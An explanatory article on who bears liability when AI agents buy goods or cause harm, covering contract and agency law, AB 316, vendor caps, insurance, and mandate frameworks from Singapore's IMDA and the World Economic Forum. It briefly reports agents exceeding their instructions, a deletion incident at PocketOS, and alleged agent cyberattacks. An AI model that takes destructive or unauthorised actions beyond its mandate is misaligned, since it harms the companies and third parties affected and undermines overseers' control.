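The decision also concerned a statement rather than a purchase. The tribunal held only that Air Canada had been careless, not that a chatbot could change the terms of a contract. An employer is generally liable for an employee's carelessness at work, even if it chose and trained the employee well. But software can't be careless in the legal sense, so the customer has to show that the company was careless in choosing, testing or monitoring it. A company that tested its chatbot on thousands of questions and corrected errors within a day might therefore have a defense that it would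 lack if an employee had given the same wrong answer. The tribunal did not have to decide whether this defense would succeed, but its statement that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website suggests that it would have had little sympathy for it.

### Why an AI agent is not an agent in law

In law, an agent is a person or company that agrees to act for someone else, called the principal, and can make contracts on the principal's behalf. The agent owes the principal duties, such as loyalty, and the principal can sue an agent that breaks them. An AI agent can't accept such duties, own money or be a defendant. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, therefore treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

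The law instead holds the company responsible through attribution, the rule that treats an act of software as the act of the person or company using it. Similarly, the owner of a vending machine sells a drink whenever a customer pays, even though the owner doesn't know about the sale and the machine has no legal authority.

American law on electronic contracts settled much of this before AI agents existed. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York, along with the District of Columbia, has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognizes contracts made by software.

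The state act calls such software an "electronic agent", but the name does not make it an agent in the legal sense. Under *Automated Transactions* in the Minnesota Statutes, that state's version of the act, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A company therefore can't escape a purchase merely because nobody approved it. The act leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law, including the rules on mistake that decided Quoine v B2C2.

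### When a customer can undo an error

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act also lets people undo some of their own errors. Suppose a customer orders pillows from a shop's AI agent and types 22 instead of 2. If the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she can cancel the order, as long as she notifies the shop promptly, follows its reasonable instructions for returning the goods and has not benefited from them. The shop can avoid this by having its agent show her the full order to confirm.

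This right probably doesn't help a company whose own agent orders too much, because it covers errors that an individual makes when dealing with the other party's software. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) asks whether an agent's purchase should remain open until the user has had time to review it, and describes the practical effect of these rules as largely untested. If courts allowed this, a supplier could not be sure that an agent's order was final.

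A second rule could be more useful to companies. If both sides agreed on a security procedure that would have caught an error, and only one followed it, the one that followed it may be able to reverse the transaction. For instance, a buyer and a supplier could agree that the supplier will check every order against a list of limits. If the supplier skipped the check, it might lose the right to enforce an order above the limit.

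Virginia has a broader rule in a separate law on software and other computer information. Under the Code of Virginia's *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents*, a court may grant relief if a contract between electronic agents resulted from "fraud, electronic mistake, or the like". A company that ordered too many software licenses could try to use this rule, which does not cover orders for goods such as chairs.

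### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, UNCITRAL (2024), has drafted a model law that states the attribution rule more directly. An act of an automated system, including an AI system, is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. A party can't escape attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.

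If several companies are involved, it may be unclear which one "uses" the system. UNCITRAL's official guide lists factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the act. A company that rents an agent from a vendor, sets its budget and receives the goods is clearly the user. The guide also separates attribution from liability. Attribution only identifies whose act it was, and other law determines what that person owes.

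An optional article softens the result by barring the other side from relying on an act that the company could not reasonably have expected, if the other side knew or should have known that the company didn't expect it. This is more generous to the company than the majority's reasoning in Quoine v B2C2, because no one has to examine what a programmer was thinking. But the first condition may become harder to meet as companies learn how often agents misread instructions, because a company can reasonably be expected to foresee a common error.

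The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) without a vote on December 4, but the Model Law is binding only in countries that enact it. UNCITRAL's (2026) status table of September 1, 2026, has no column for this law, so it cannot show whether any country has done so. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a separate project to make it easier for Commonwealth countries to adopt UNCITRAL's newer model laws.

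### What California's AB 316 prohibits

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) deals with harm rather than contracts. A company sued over harm from AI that it developed, modified or used may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law firm Baker Botts, which calls the ban "narrow but targeted", says the governor approved the bill on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

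The ruling is narrow because the company keeps its other defenses. Suppose a property manager's AI agent turns off the heating in a building it believes is empty, and frozen pipes flood a tenant's shop. The manager can't argue that the agent made the decision by itself, but can still argue that the pipes had burst before the heating went off, that nobody could have foreseen the damage, or that the tenant was partly at fault for ignoring a leak.

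AB 316 therefore doesn't make companies pay for everything their agents do. The tenant would normally still have to prove that the manager was careless, and the manager could replace the banned argument with a claim that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) reply in *Law at the Speed of AI* that a company only has to foresee the general kind of harm, and that published cases of agents exceeding their instructions have made such harm foreseeable. That argument is strong after incidents such as the deletion at PocketOS, but weaker if an agent causes a kind of harm that nobody has reported before.

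### Would agency law give a better answer?

Some lawyers expect courts to borrow from the law on human agents, even though software can't be an agent in the legal sense. The Fashion Law's *Agentic AI Is Reshaping Commerce. Is the Law Ready?* predicts that courts will apply existing rules on delegated authority and automated contracts to many purchases by AI. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* likewise says that much of the legal analysis concerns identity and authority, although a court must also decide when a contract formed and on which terms.

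Suppose a company with eight hotels needs 200 chairs in total, at $50 each. Its AI agent is allowed to spend up to $10,000 per order, but it misreads the request as 200 chairs for each hotel and orders 1,600 for $80,000. The supplier doesn't know about the limit.

If the order counts as the company's own act, the internal limit makes no difference. Under agency law, by contrast, the agent had no actual authority to spend more than $10,000, so the supplier would have to rely on apparent authority, as in the case of the pilot's fuel card. Apparent authority must come from the company's own conduct, so an agent can't create it just by claiming to have it. The hotel company may have created it by giving the agent a company email address, introducing it to the supplier or paying for its earlier orders.

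| What the supplier knew | If the order is the company's own act | If agency law applies |
|---|---|---|
| The company had paid for similar orders before | The company pays | The company pays, because its conduct suggested that the agent had authority |
| No earlier order exceeded $8,000 | The company pays unless it can prove a mistake that the supplier knew of or should have noticed | Uncertain, because an order ten times larger may call for a telephone call |
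| The company had announced the $10,000 limit | The company probably has a good defense under the contract or the rules on mistake | The company does not have to pay |

The two approaches therefore differ mainly for unusual orders. Agency law gives the supplier a reason to ask about these, which takes very little effort. But 1,600 chairs may not look suspicious to a supplier that knows the company has eight hotels. The company could have prevented the order with a hard limit in its ordering system, so it seems fair for the company to pay.

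A supplier can normally sue a human agent who falsely claimed to have authority, but it can't sue software. If the company escapes the contract, the supplier would bear the whole loss unless the company or the software vendor had done something else wrong. Courts should therefore be reluctant to release a company from a contract because of a limit on the agent's authority that only the company's own staff could see.

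The company also has to act quickly once it discovers the order. A principal can ratify an unauthorized contract by accepting it afterward, and using the goods is strong evidence of acceptance. If the hotel company puts the 1,600 chairs in its dining rooms, it will struggle to argue a month later that the agent had no authority to buy them.

Blycha and colleagues propose a different solution, a registry that would connect each AI agent to a legally responsible person and to machine-readable limits on its authority. The supplier's system could then see the $10,000 limit and reject the order before shipping. This would be useful between companies that don't know each other, while for regular suppliers a sentence in the contract would achieve much the same thing. The registry would help much less if few suppliers used it, and the proposal still lacks evidence from practice.

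### Recent cases about AI agents

Courts have begun to rule on AI agents, but mostly in disputes about access or discrimination. In March 2026, a federal court issued a preliminary injunction in Amazon v. Perplexity, a case about an AI shopping agent. According to Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction*, the court found that the agent may have violated federal hacking law by using Amazon's site despite an express ban, even though the user had authorized the agent. The order is temporary, so the final result may differ. A company should check whether a supplier's website allows agents, because the company's own permission may not be enough.

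In Mobley v. Workday, a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed in July 2024 that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, had acted as the employer's agent. The alleged agent was the company, not its software. If the claim succeeds, people harmed by automated decisions may be able to sue the vendor as well as the company that used its product. A contract clause that makes the customer responsible for everything would not necessarily protect the vendor from these suits, because the people suing never signed the contract.

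According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over alleged cyberattacks by its agents, including the July incident at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. No court has yet ruled on these allegations, which concern a developer's precautions rather than a customer's purchase.

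No court appears to have decided whether a company must pay for goods its AI agent ordered against instructions. The first decisions may remain private, because many commercial contracts send disputes to arbitration. AAA-ICDR, a large arbitration organization, warns in *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* of disputes in which nobody can explain what an agent agreed to or on whose authority. AAA-ICDR would benefit from handling such disputes, but companies can easily prepare for them by keeping dated records of each agent's limits and instructions.

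### Recovering the loss from the vendor

A company that has to pay the supplier may try to recover its loss from the agent's vendor. The Model Law doesn't cover such claims, so they depend mainly on the contract between the company and the vendor. The company first has to show that the vendor broke a promise. It has a good claim if the vendor sold a spending limit that was supposed to block orders above $10,000 and the limit failed. If an employee merely wrote "do not spend more than $10,000" in the agent's instructions, the vendor will probably reply that it never promised the agent would always follow them.

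A company with a good claim against its software vendor may still recover little, because contracts often cap the vendor's liability at a year's fees. If the vendor charges $1,000 a month, the cap is $12,000. Contracts also commonly exclude indirect losses, and the two sides may disagree about whether money lost on reselling unwanted chairs counts as indirect.

An indemnity is a promise to cover certain losses, usually from claims by outsiders. A software vendor might promise to pay if someone sues the customer because the product infringes a copyright. That promise would not cover a chair supplier's demand for payment. A company that wants protection against unauthorized purchases has to ask for an indemnity that explicitly covers them, and check whether the liability cap applies to it.

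An article in the National Law Review advises customers to define what the agent may do, require approval for sensitive actions, and obtain rights to notice and audits. It also argues that a vendor should not advertise an agent as ready for business use while refusing meaningful responsibility for unauthorized acts. A small customer may lack the bargaining power to change standard terms, but it can still compare the vendor's liability cap with the most its agent could spend before anyone notices a fault. If the cap is $12,000 and the possible loss is $240,000, the company should reduce the agent's limits or accept that it could bear at least $228,000 of the loss itself.

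### Product liability and insurance

Product liability law is unlikely to help the hotel company. American courts generally don't allow a buyer to use it for purely financial losses. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. But only individuals can claim under it, and only for injury, damage to private property or the loss of personal data.

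The directive matters more to a company whose agent controls something physical. If AI software turns off a home's heating in winter and the pipes burst, the owner may be able to claim against the software's maker without proving carelessness. Blycha and colleagues note that courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. The maker therefore can't assume it is free of liability for behavior the software learned later.

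The hotel company's insurance probably won't cover the chairs either. General liability insurance covers outsiders' claims for injury, property damage and some other wrongs, such as defamation, but the price of the chairs is the company's own debt. Crime insurance usually requires theft or fraud, and the agent committed neither. Cyber insurance may cover the cost of restoring data after an attack, but an insurer could dispute a claim if the policyholder's own agent deleted the data using a valid password.

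Insurers have also begun to exclude AI-related claims from policies that might otherwise have covered them. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard insurance forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in American general liability policies. If a retailer's AI agent writes to customers that a competitor sells counterfeit goods and the competitor sues, an ordinary policy might cover the claim, but a policy with a broad AI exclusion would not. Because each insurer can choose whether to add the exclusion, a company should ask about it at every renewal, even if its use of AI hasn't changed.

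### Who pays for the $80,000 order

Suppose the hotel company discovers its mistake only after the 1,600 chairs arrive. It keeps the 200 it needed and resells the other 1,400 for $30 each. Its contract with the vendor has the $12,000 cap.

| Step | Likely result | Company's remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier claims the price | The company pays $80,000, which is $70,000 more than it planned to spend | $70,000 |
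| The company resells the spare chairs | It receives $42,000 | $28,000 |
| The company claims against the vendor | It recovers up to $12,000 if the vendor's spending limit failed, and probably nothing if the limit was only in the instructions | $16,000 or $28,000 |
| The company claims on its insurance | It probably receives nothing from a standard policy | $16,000 or $28,000 |

If the chairs carried the hotels' name and nobody else wanted them, the company would lose the full $70,000 and the vendor would still owe at most $12,000. Discovering the mistake earlier would help the company more than hiring a better lawyer. If the company canceled the 1,400 spare chairs before the supplier shipped them, the supplier might claim its lost profit. At $10 a chair, that would be $14,000, half of what the company would lose if it took the chairs and resold them. The supplier might also waive the claim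 to keep a good customer.

Insurance written specifically for AI errors, with a $10,000 deductible, would pay $18,000 of the $28,000 loss. The insurer could then usually take over the company's claim against the vendor, but the $12,000 cap would still apply. The policy would determine how the company and the insurer share any money they recover. Depending on its internal rules, the company might also question the employee who set up the agent.

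A company can protect itself most easily by telling the supplier in advance that it will not honor an agent's order above $10,000 without written confirmation from a named employee. A supplier that accepts this term can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has authority to spend $80,000. Announcing a limit on order size also does less harm in negotiations than revealing a budget, because the supplier doesn't learn how much the company would pay for each chair. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains a working draft of standard terms for automated contracts, though the European Law Institute has not yet adopted it.

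## Written rules for agents' authority in Singapore and at the World Economic Forum

Courts are likely to treat an agent's purchase as the company's own, so a company needs a clear record of what it allowed the agent to buy. Two organizations have proposed ways to write one. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, gives general guidance to companies that use agents. *AI Agents in Action* (2026), which the World Economic Forum produced with the consultancy Capgemini, contains a form called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), which a company fills in for each use of an agent.

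Neither document is legally binding. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The World Economic Forum has no power to make law and describes its profile as an early contribution toward a standard.

Singapore's minister for digital development announced the framework on January 22, according to her ministry's press release, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). In that first version, IMDA recommended human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, along with regular audits of the approvers. After feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA published version 1.5 on May 20 and updated it on June 5. The new version adds warning signs of careless approval, a procedure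 for reviewing changes to an agent, and further risk factors, such as using an agent that another company operates.

### What a company should record

Both frameworks separate what an agent may do from how independently it may act. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) calls the first "authority" and the second "autonomy". For example, an agent that may place orders of up to $500 but must ask before each one has some authority and very little autonomy.

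The researchers tested their measure of autonomy in a simulated beer supply chain. More autonomy tended to help the companies near the producer and harm those near the customer, although autonomy was only weakly linked to costs. The result is a reason to set an agent's autonomy task by task, but a simulation can't establish how much a real purchasing agent should have.

The ACAP's seven sections cover the agent's identity and scope, the workflow and data it uses, its authority, the controls that enforce its limits, the test results that justify its release, a log of incidents and changes, and the signatures. A company that uses the same agent for office supplies and for freight would fill in two profiles.

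The section on authority contains the mandate. The company classifies each action as permitted, conditional or prohibited. It then enters the actions with serious consequences in a register, which lists why each one is serious, whether the company can reverse it, what check it must pass, who approves it and where disputes go. For example, ordering from an unfamiliar supplier could be conditional because the supplier may be fraudulent and the money may be hard to recover.

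IMDA gives more detail on the agent's identity, but provides no such form. Each agent should have its own identity in a central list, and the company should record who delegated authority to it. That person should not be able to give the agent more authority than they have. This sets only a maximum, so the company also has to follow IMDA's advice to grant the least access the task requires.

| Question | IMDA | World Economic Forum |
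|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | Leaders, product teams, security staff and users each have duties | A named deployment owner and a named risk owner |
| What needs approval? | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | Every action on the register, by a person or by software |
| What triggers a review? | Changes to the model, tools, business or law, and poor performance | Scheduled dates, incidents, and changes to scope, tools or authority |
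| How does authority end? | Permissions expire, and the company removes identities it no longer needs | The company revokes access and hands the agent's tasks to someone else |

The World Economic Forum's approach to ownership is better than IMDA's, which allows a company to link an agent's identity to a department or even a supervising agent. If the agent starts ordering the wrong goods on a Sunday, a colleague needs to be able to phone a person who can stop it. Under the Forum's approach, the deployment owner answers for the agent's results, while the risk owner approves its authority and any later increase. Because the roles are separate, the manager who benefits from the agent can't expand its authority alone.

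The World Economic Forum also has a rule for agents that call other agents. The second agent may do only what both are authorized to do. Suppose a maintenance agent with a $200 limit asks a purchasing agent with a $500 limit to order a pump. The purchasing agent may spend no more than $200 on that request. Otherwise, anyone with access to the maintenance agent could use it to spend up to the purchasing agent's limit.

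Neither framework specifies how large a company's limits should be. The World Economic Forum suggests spending caps, but mainly to control the cost of running the agent, such as charges for repeated calls to an AI model. An agent could stay within a $50 cap on model use and still order $50,000 of goods, so the company needs a separate cap for purchases.

### How reversibility affects approval

IMDA treats risk as a combination of how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. A complex task, wide autonomy or exposure to untrusted websites makes a mistake more likely. Access to sensitive data, a low tolerance for errors and actions that are hard to reverse make a mistake more harmful. Moving a meeting is easy to reverse, but a sale or contract may create obligations to someone outside the company.

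IMDA describes how Dayos, a software company, applied this approach to its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how severe a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | Agent's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Acts without an engineer, with an audit every two weeks |
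| 30% | Corrections to accounting codes and links between systems | Proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Releases to live systems, changes to security settings | None |

The three questions are sensible, but Dayos's answers are open to challenge. It counts access requests as fully reversible, but revoking access doesn't undo the disclosure of a confidential file someone has already read, and an audit two weeks later would come too late to prevent it. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in license fees but gives no error rate, so its experience doesn't show that the categories are safe.

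IMDA lists payments and outgoing messages as examples of irreversible actions that may need human approval. A company that required approval for every payment and every email to a supplier would get little benefit from a purchasing agent. IMDA also describes an arrangement in which a person approves only payments above a set amount.

A company can avoid much of the problem by letting the agent order goods but not pay for them. Accounts staff pay after the goods arrive, as they would for an employee's order. If the supplier accepts returns, the company can reverse most mistakes for the cost of postage. Goods made to order are harder to return, so a person should approve them even when they are cheap.

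The World Economic Forum also accepts checks by software instead of a person, provided the checks follow fixed rules. This suits purchasing, since a program can compare a price with a list more reliably than a tired manager.

### A sample mandate for a purchasing agent

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to reorder office and packaging supplies for one factory. The company expects about 20 orders a month, averaging $300 each, or $6,000 in total. The invented mandate below combines the two frameworks with the company's own limits. The last column shows what enforces each rule.

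| Subject | Rule | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Goods and suppliers | 120 listed items, each with a maximum price, from eight approved suppliers | Ordering system |
| Prohibited acts | New suppliers, custom-made goods, subscriptions, prepayment and changes to bank details | Ordering system, and no access to supplier records |
| Transaction limit | $500, counting orders for the same item within seven days as one | Ordering system |
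| Cumulative caps | $1,500 a day and $8,000 in any 30 days, with no more than $3,000 of that from one supplier | Ordering system, which suspends the agent until the owner releases it |
| First orders | A person approves the first order of each item, and the first five orders after a change of model, instructions or price list | Ordering system |
| Price escalation | The office manager decides if a price is 15% above the last one or 60% below it | Ordering system |
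| Other escalation | The office manager decides if the stock figures look wrong | Agent's instructions |
| No reply | The request lapses after one working day, and a named deputy receives a message | Ordering system |
| Owner | The head of operations owns the mandate, and the finance director accepts the risk | Two signatures |
| Separate duties | Warehouse staff confirm deliveries, and accounts staff pay | Access rights |
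| Logs | The request, pages read, options compared, checks passed, order and approver | Storage that the agent cannot change |
| Review and expiry | Review after one month, then every three months. Expiry after six months unless both signatories renew | The agent's account closes automatically |

The company should be able to read its worst case from the mandate. A faulty agent could commit at most $1,500 before the next morning and $8,000 before someone had to intervene. The $8,000 limit applies "in any 30 days" because, with a cap per calendar month, an agent that became faulty in late March could commit $8,000 by March 31 and another $8,000 in early April.

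One limit can also block an order that another would allow. Suppose a supplier emails that a carton of boxes now costs $48 and that the minimum order is ten. The $480 order is below the transaction limit, which alone would allow it. But if the price list allows at most $40 a carton, the ordering system rejects the order.

Only one rule depends on the agent's judgment. The agent may miss an error in the stock figures, such as boxes entered as cartons. The owner can manage this risk by checking five orders a month against the shelves. IMDA recommends such extra monitoring wherever a limit is less reliable.

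If the office manager is on vacation, the request lapses and the agent doesn't place the order. This follows IMDA's advice to deny an action by default when no approver is available. A missed order for printer toner is at worst an inconvenience, but a missed order for a part that keeps the production line running could cost more than a bad one. The company should name a second approver for such parts.

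### When to change, renew or withdraw the mandate

The World Economic Forum recommends increasing an agent's authority only when evidence from its work supports the change. That evidence is hard to gather when an agent works slowly. After six months, the agent in the example will have placed about 120 orders. Even if all of them were correct, the company could be 95% confident only that the error rate was below about 2.5%. That isn't enough evidence to raise the $500 limit to $2,000, but it may justify renewing the mandate unchanged.

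IMDA suggests a full review when an agent gets a new model or greater autonomy, and a lighter one for minor changes, such as refinements to its instructions. Changing "reorder when stock is low" to "make sure we never run out" looks minor but could double the agent's spending, so it is safer to base the level of review on what a change could affect.

An expiry date ends an agent's authority even if the company forgets to revoke it. IMDA describes a strict version of this at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company that uses a payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director must issue a digital authorization that covers only that month, or the agent can't pay anyone. The authorization lists the records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Separate hardware then blocks anything outside these terms.

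The ceiling doesn't limit individual payments, however. If base salaries total $1 million and the margin is 5%, the agent could overpay one employee by $50,000 without exceeding the ceiling. Terminal 3 therefore also needs a check on each payment. Renewing an authorization every month makes sense for one large payment, but for a purchasing agent with small orders, people would soon approve the renewals without thinking.

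The World Economic Forum advises companies that retire an agent to remove its credentials, close its automatic connections and assign its remaining tasks to someone. If nobody takes over the purchasing agent's tasks, for example, the factory runs out of boxes. Before the launch, the company should also test whether it can pause the agent and revoke its access.

The paperwork could cost the company most of what the agent saves. If the company spends 20 hours writing the sample mandate and three hours on each of four reviews in the first year, at $60 an hour, it pays $1,920. If the agent saves ten minutes on each of 240 orders, it saves $2,400. That leaves $480, before the cost of the software. A full profile is therefore hard to justify for a single small agent, but ten factories could spread the cost by sharing one mandate with different item lists. The World Economic Forum advises companies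 to match the level of detail to the risk.

There is also little evidence so far that either framework reduces losses. In IMDA's case studies, companies describe their own systems, and the World Economic Forum drew on workshops and interviews. Capgemini sells advice on adopting AI, so it benefits if companies find the process complicated. A large company could test the ACAP by introducing it in half of its departments first and comparing the number and cost of their wrong orders with the other half's.

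### Who answers inside the company

The person who approves an act is responsible for it, and the people who decide which acts need no approval are responsible for those rules. If a clerk orders 500 unwanted boxes, the company can ask the clerk why, but if an agent orders them within its mandate, the company has to ask who set the limits, because no person chose to order the boxes.

In the sample mandate, the head of operations is responsible for the items, suppliers and limits. The finance director is responsible for accepting the possible loss and making sure someone tested the controls. The board would not normally read the mandate of an agent that buys boxes. IMDA gives boards and senior executives the broader tasks of deciding what the company may use agents for, how it manages risk and how problems are reported to them.

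A board should also ask for the combined exposure, since the caps of separate agents add up and no single owner sees the total.

| What went wrong | Who should answer |
|---|---|
| The agent followed every rule, but the factory didn't need the goods | The head of operations, who set the stock rules |
| The office manager approved an absurd price | The office manager, or the head of operations if requests came too fast to read |
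| The ordering system did not enforce the $500 limit | The finance director, who accepted the risk without seeing a test, and the engineers who built the limit |
| The company's agents together spent too much | The executives and the board, who set no total |

An owner who is responsible for an agent's rules can answer every complaint by saying that the agent stayed within its limits, and may have little reason to tighten them. Charging bad purchases to the owner's budget would help, because a head of operations who has to pay for unwanted boxes will take more interest in the stock rules. But an owner who bears the losses and sees none of the savings will make the limits too tight, so the savings should go to the same budget.

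The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of companies with shares listed in the United States to certify each quarterly and annual report, including statements about the company's controls. Management must assess every year whether the company's controls over financial reporting work, and at larger companies an outside auditor must give an opinion on them. Knight Capital's chief executive had to sign a comparable certificate for trading limits.

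Under SEC rules, these controls cover spending as well as bookkeeping, and include reasonable assurance that a company spends money only as its management and directors have authorized. American securities law also accepts "general or specific" authorization by management, so a signed mandate can authorize an order that no manager saw. The company must still be able to show that the agent stayed within the mandate, and a limit that exists only in the agent's instructions would be poor evidence of that.

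Most listed American companies assess their controls using a framework from COSO, a body formed by five accounting and finance associations. The framework covers five areas: the company's general attitude to control, risk assessment, specific controls, information and monitoring. The mandate is only one of the specific controls. Even a well-written mandate won't satisfy the part on monitoring if nobody checks whether the ordering system still enforces it.

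The act mainly addresses errors large enough to matter to investors. At a company with $5 billion in sales, the auditor will have little interest in an agent that buys boxes with an $8,000 cap, but might be interested in one that approves invoices or records sales. Suppose an agent orders $30 million of materials in late December, the goods arrive before the year ends, and nobody enters the bill until January. The company's year-end accounts would then understate its debts by $30 million, even if every order was sensible.

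### Evidence on thresholds and human approval

Research on public purchasing suggests that approval thresholds change what people buy. In *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (2017), the economists Palguta and Pertold studied Czech public contracts after a reform let officials choose who could bid for contracts below certain values. They found that many contracts had values just below those thresholds, and that this manipulation was associated with a threefold increase in the chance that the contract went to a company with anonymous owners.

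An agent may tend to place orders that the system accepts immediately, even though it has no friends to favor. The owner can check for this by counting the orders in each price range. If the agent placed eight orders between $400 and $450 in six months but 30 between $450 and $500, somebody should read the 30. The explanation may be innocent, such as a popular pack that costs $480. The Czech officials had motives that software lacks, so the study is better evidence about people who set an agent's tasks than about the agent.

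Approvals can fail even when nobody tries to avoid them. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine, where hospital software warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions and records their responses. In a 2006 review of 17 papers, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of these overrides were justified because the software often warned about minor risks. But doctors who correctly dismiss many warnings are more likely to dismiss later ones without reading them.

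The World Economic Forum recognizes this problem and recommends rotating approvers and reserving their attention for serious actions. IMDA describes a Tencent coding agent that can read files freely but needs approval for changes and network requests. It also explains complicated commands in ordinary language, so that users know what they are approving. IMDA doesn't report whether this led users to catch more mistakes.

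IMDA suggests tracking how often approvers reject or change an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond. As with RealPage's rents, a low rejection rate is ambiguous, because the agent may make few mistakes or the approvers may miss them. If an agent makes mistakes in ten of 500 requests (2%), an approver who rejects two requests has caught at most 20% of the mistakes, but the company can calculate this only if it already knows the error rate.

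A company could measure the share of errors its reviewers catch by planting some, as Citigroup could, and the World Economic Forum recommends regular exercises of this kind. But the company needs to plant a fair number of errors. If a reviewer catches 16 out of 20, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. If a review costs $40, the threshold formula puts the value above which review is worthwhile at about $7,100 for a 56% catch rate and about $4,300 for a 94% catch rate.

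Some users also choose to give up approvals. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

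This is reasonable for programmers, who can usually restore an earlier version of their code, but less so for purchases, because the supplier may have shipped the goods before anyone interrupts. The figures also compare different groups of people. Those who dislike agents may have stopped using Claude Code early, which would make the remaining users look more trusting even if nobody had changed their mind.

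Finance chiefs appear more cautious. Between October 23 and 31, 2025, PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed 60 chief financial officers of American companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue for *CFOs Push AI Forward but Keep a Hand on the Wheel* (2025). It found that 52% would let autonomous AI suggest changes to the timing of payments or the company's available cash, but fewer than one in three would let it reallocate budgets.

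About 31 of the 60 respondents accepted suggestions on payments, and at most 19 accepted automatic budget changes. Even if the 60 were a random sample, the 52% for payments could be off by about 13 percentage points in either direction, so the survey is too small to show whether a majority of finance chiefs would accept such suggestions.

The two questions also differ in AI's role, as well as in the type of decision. In the first, AI makes a suggestion that a person can ignore, while in the second it carries out the change. Some finance chiefs may object to giving AI control of anything, rather than to its involvement in budgets. Indeed, 43% expected large efficiency gains within a year from agents that reallocate budgets, more than the share willing to let agents do it.

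Most of the finance chiefs were also unwilling to let AI negotiate with outside parties, although Walmart had for years used AI to negotiate with small suppliers. PYMNTS Intelligence asked about negotiation in general, so some may have been thinking of a merger or a bank loan rather than a contract for shopping carts. Asking them about a $500 order, a $50,000 contract and a $50 million loan would show whether they object to the task or to the amount at risk.
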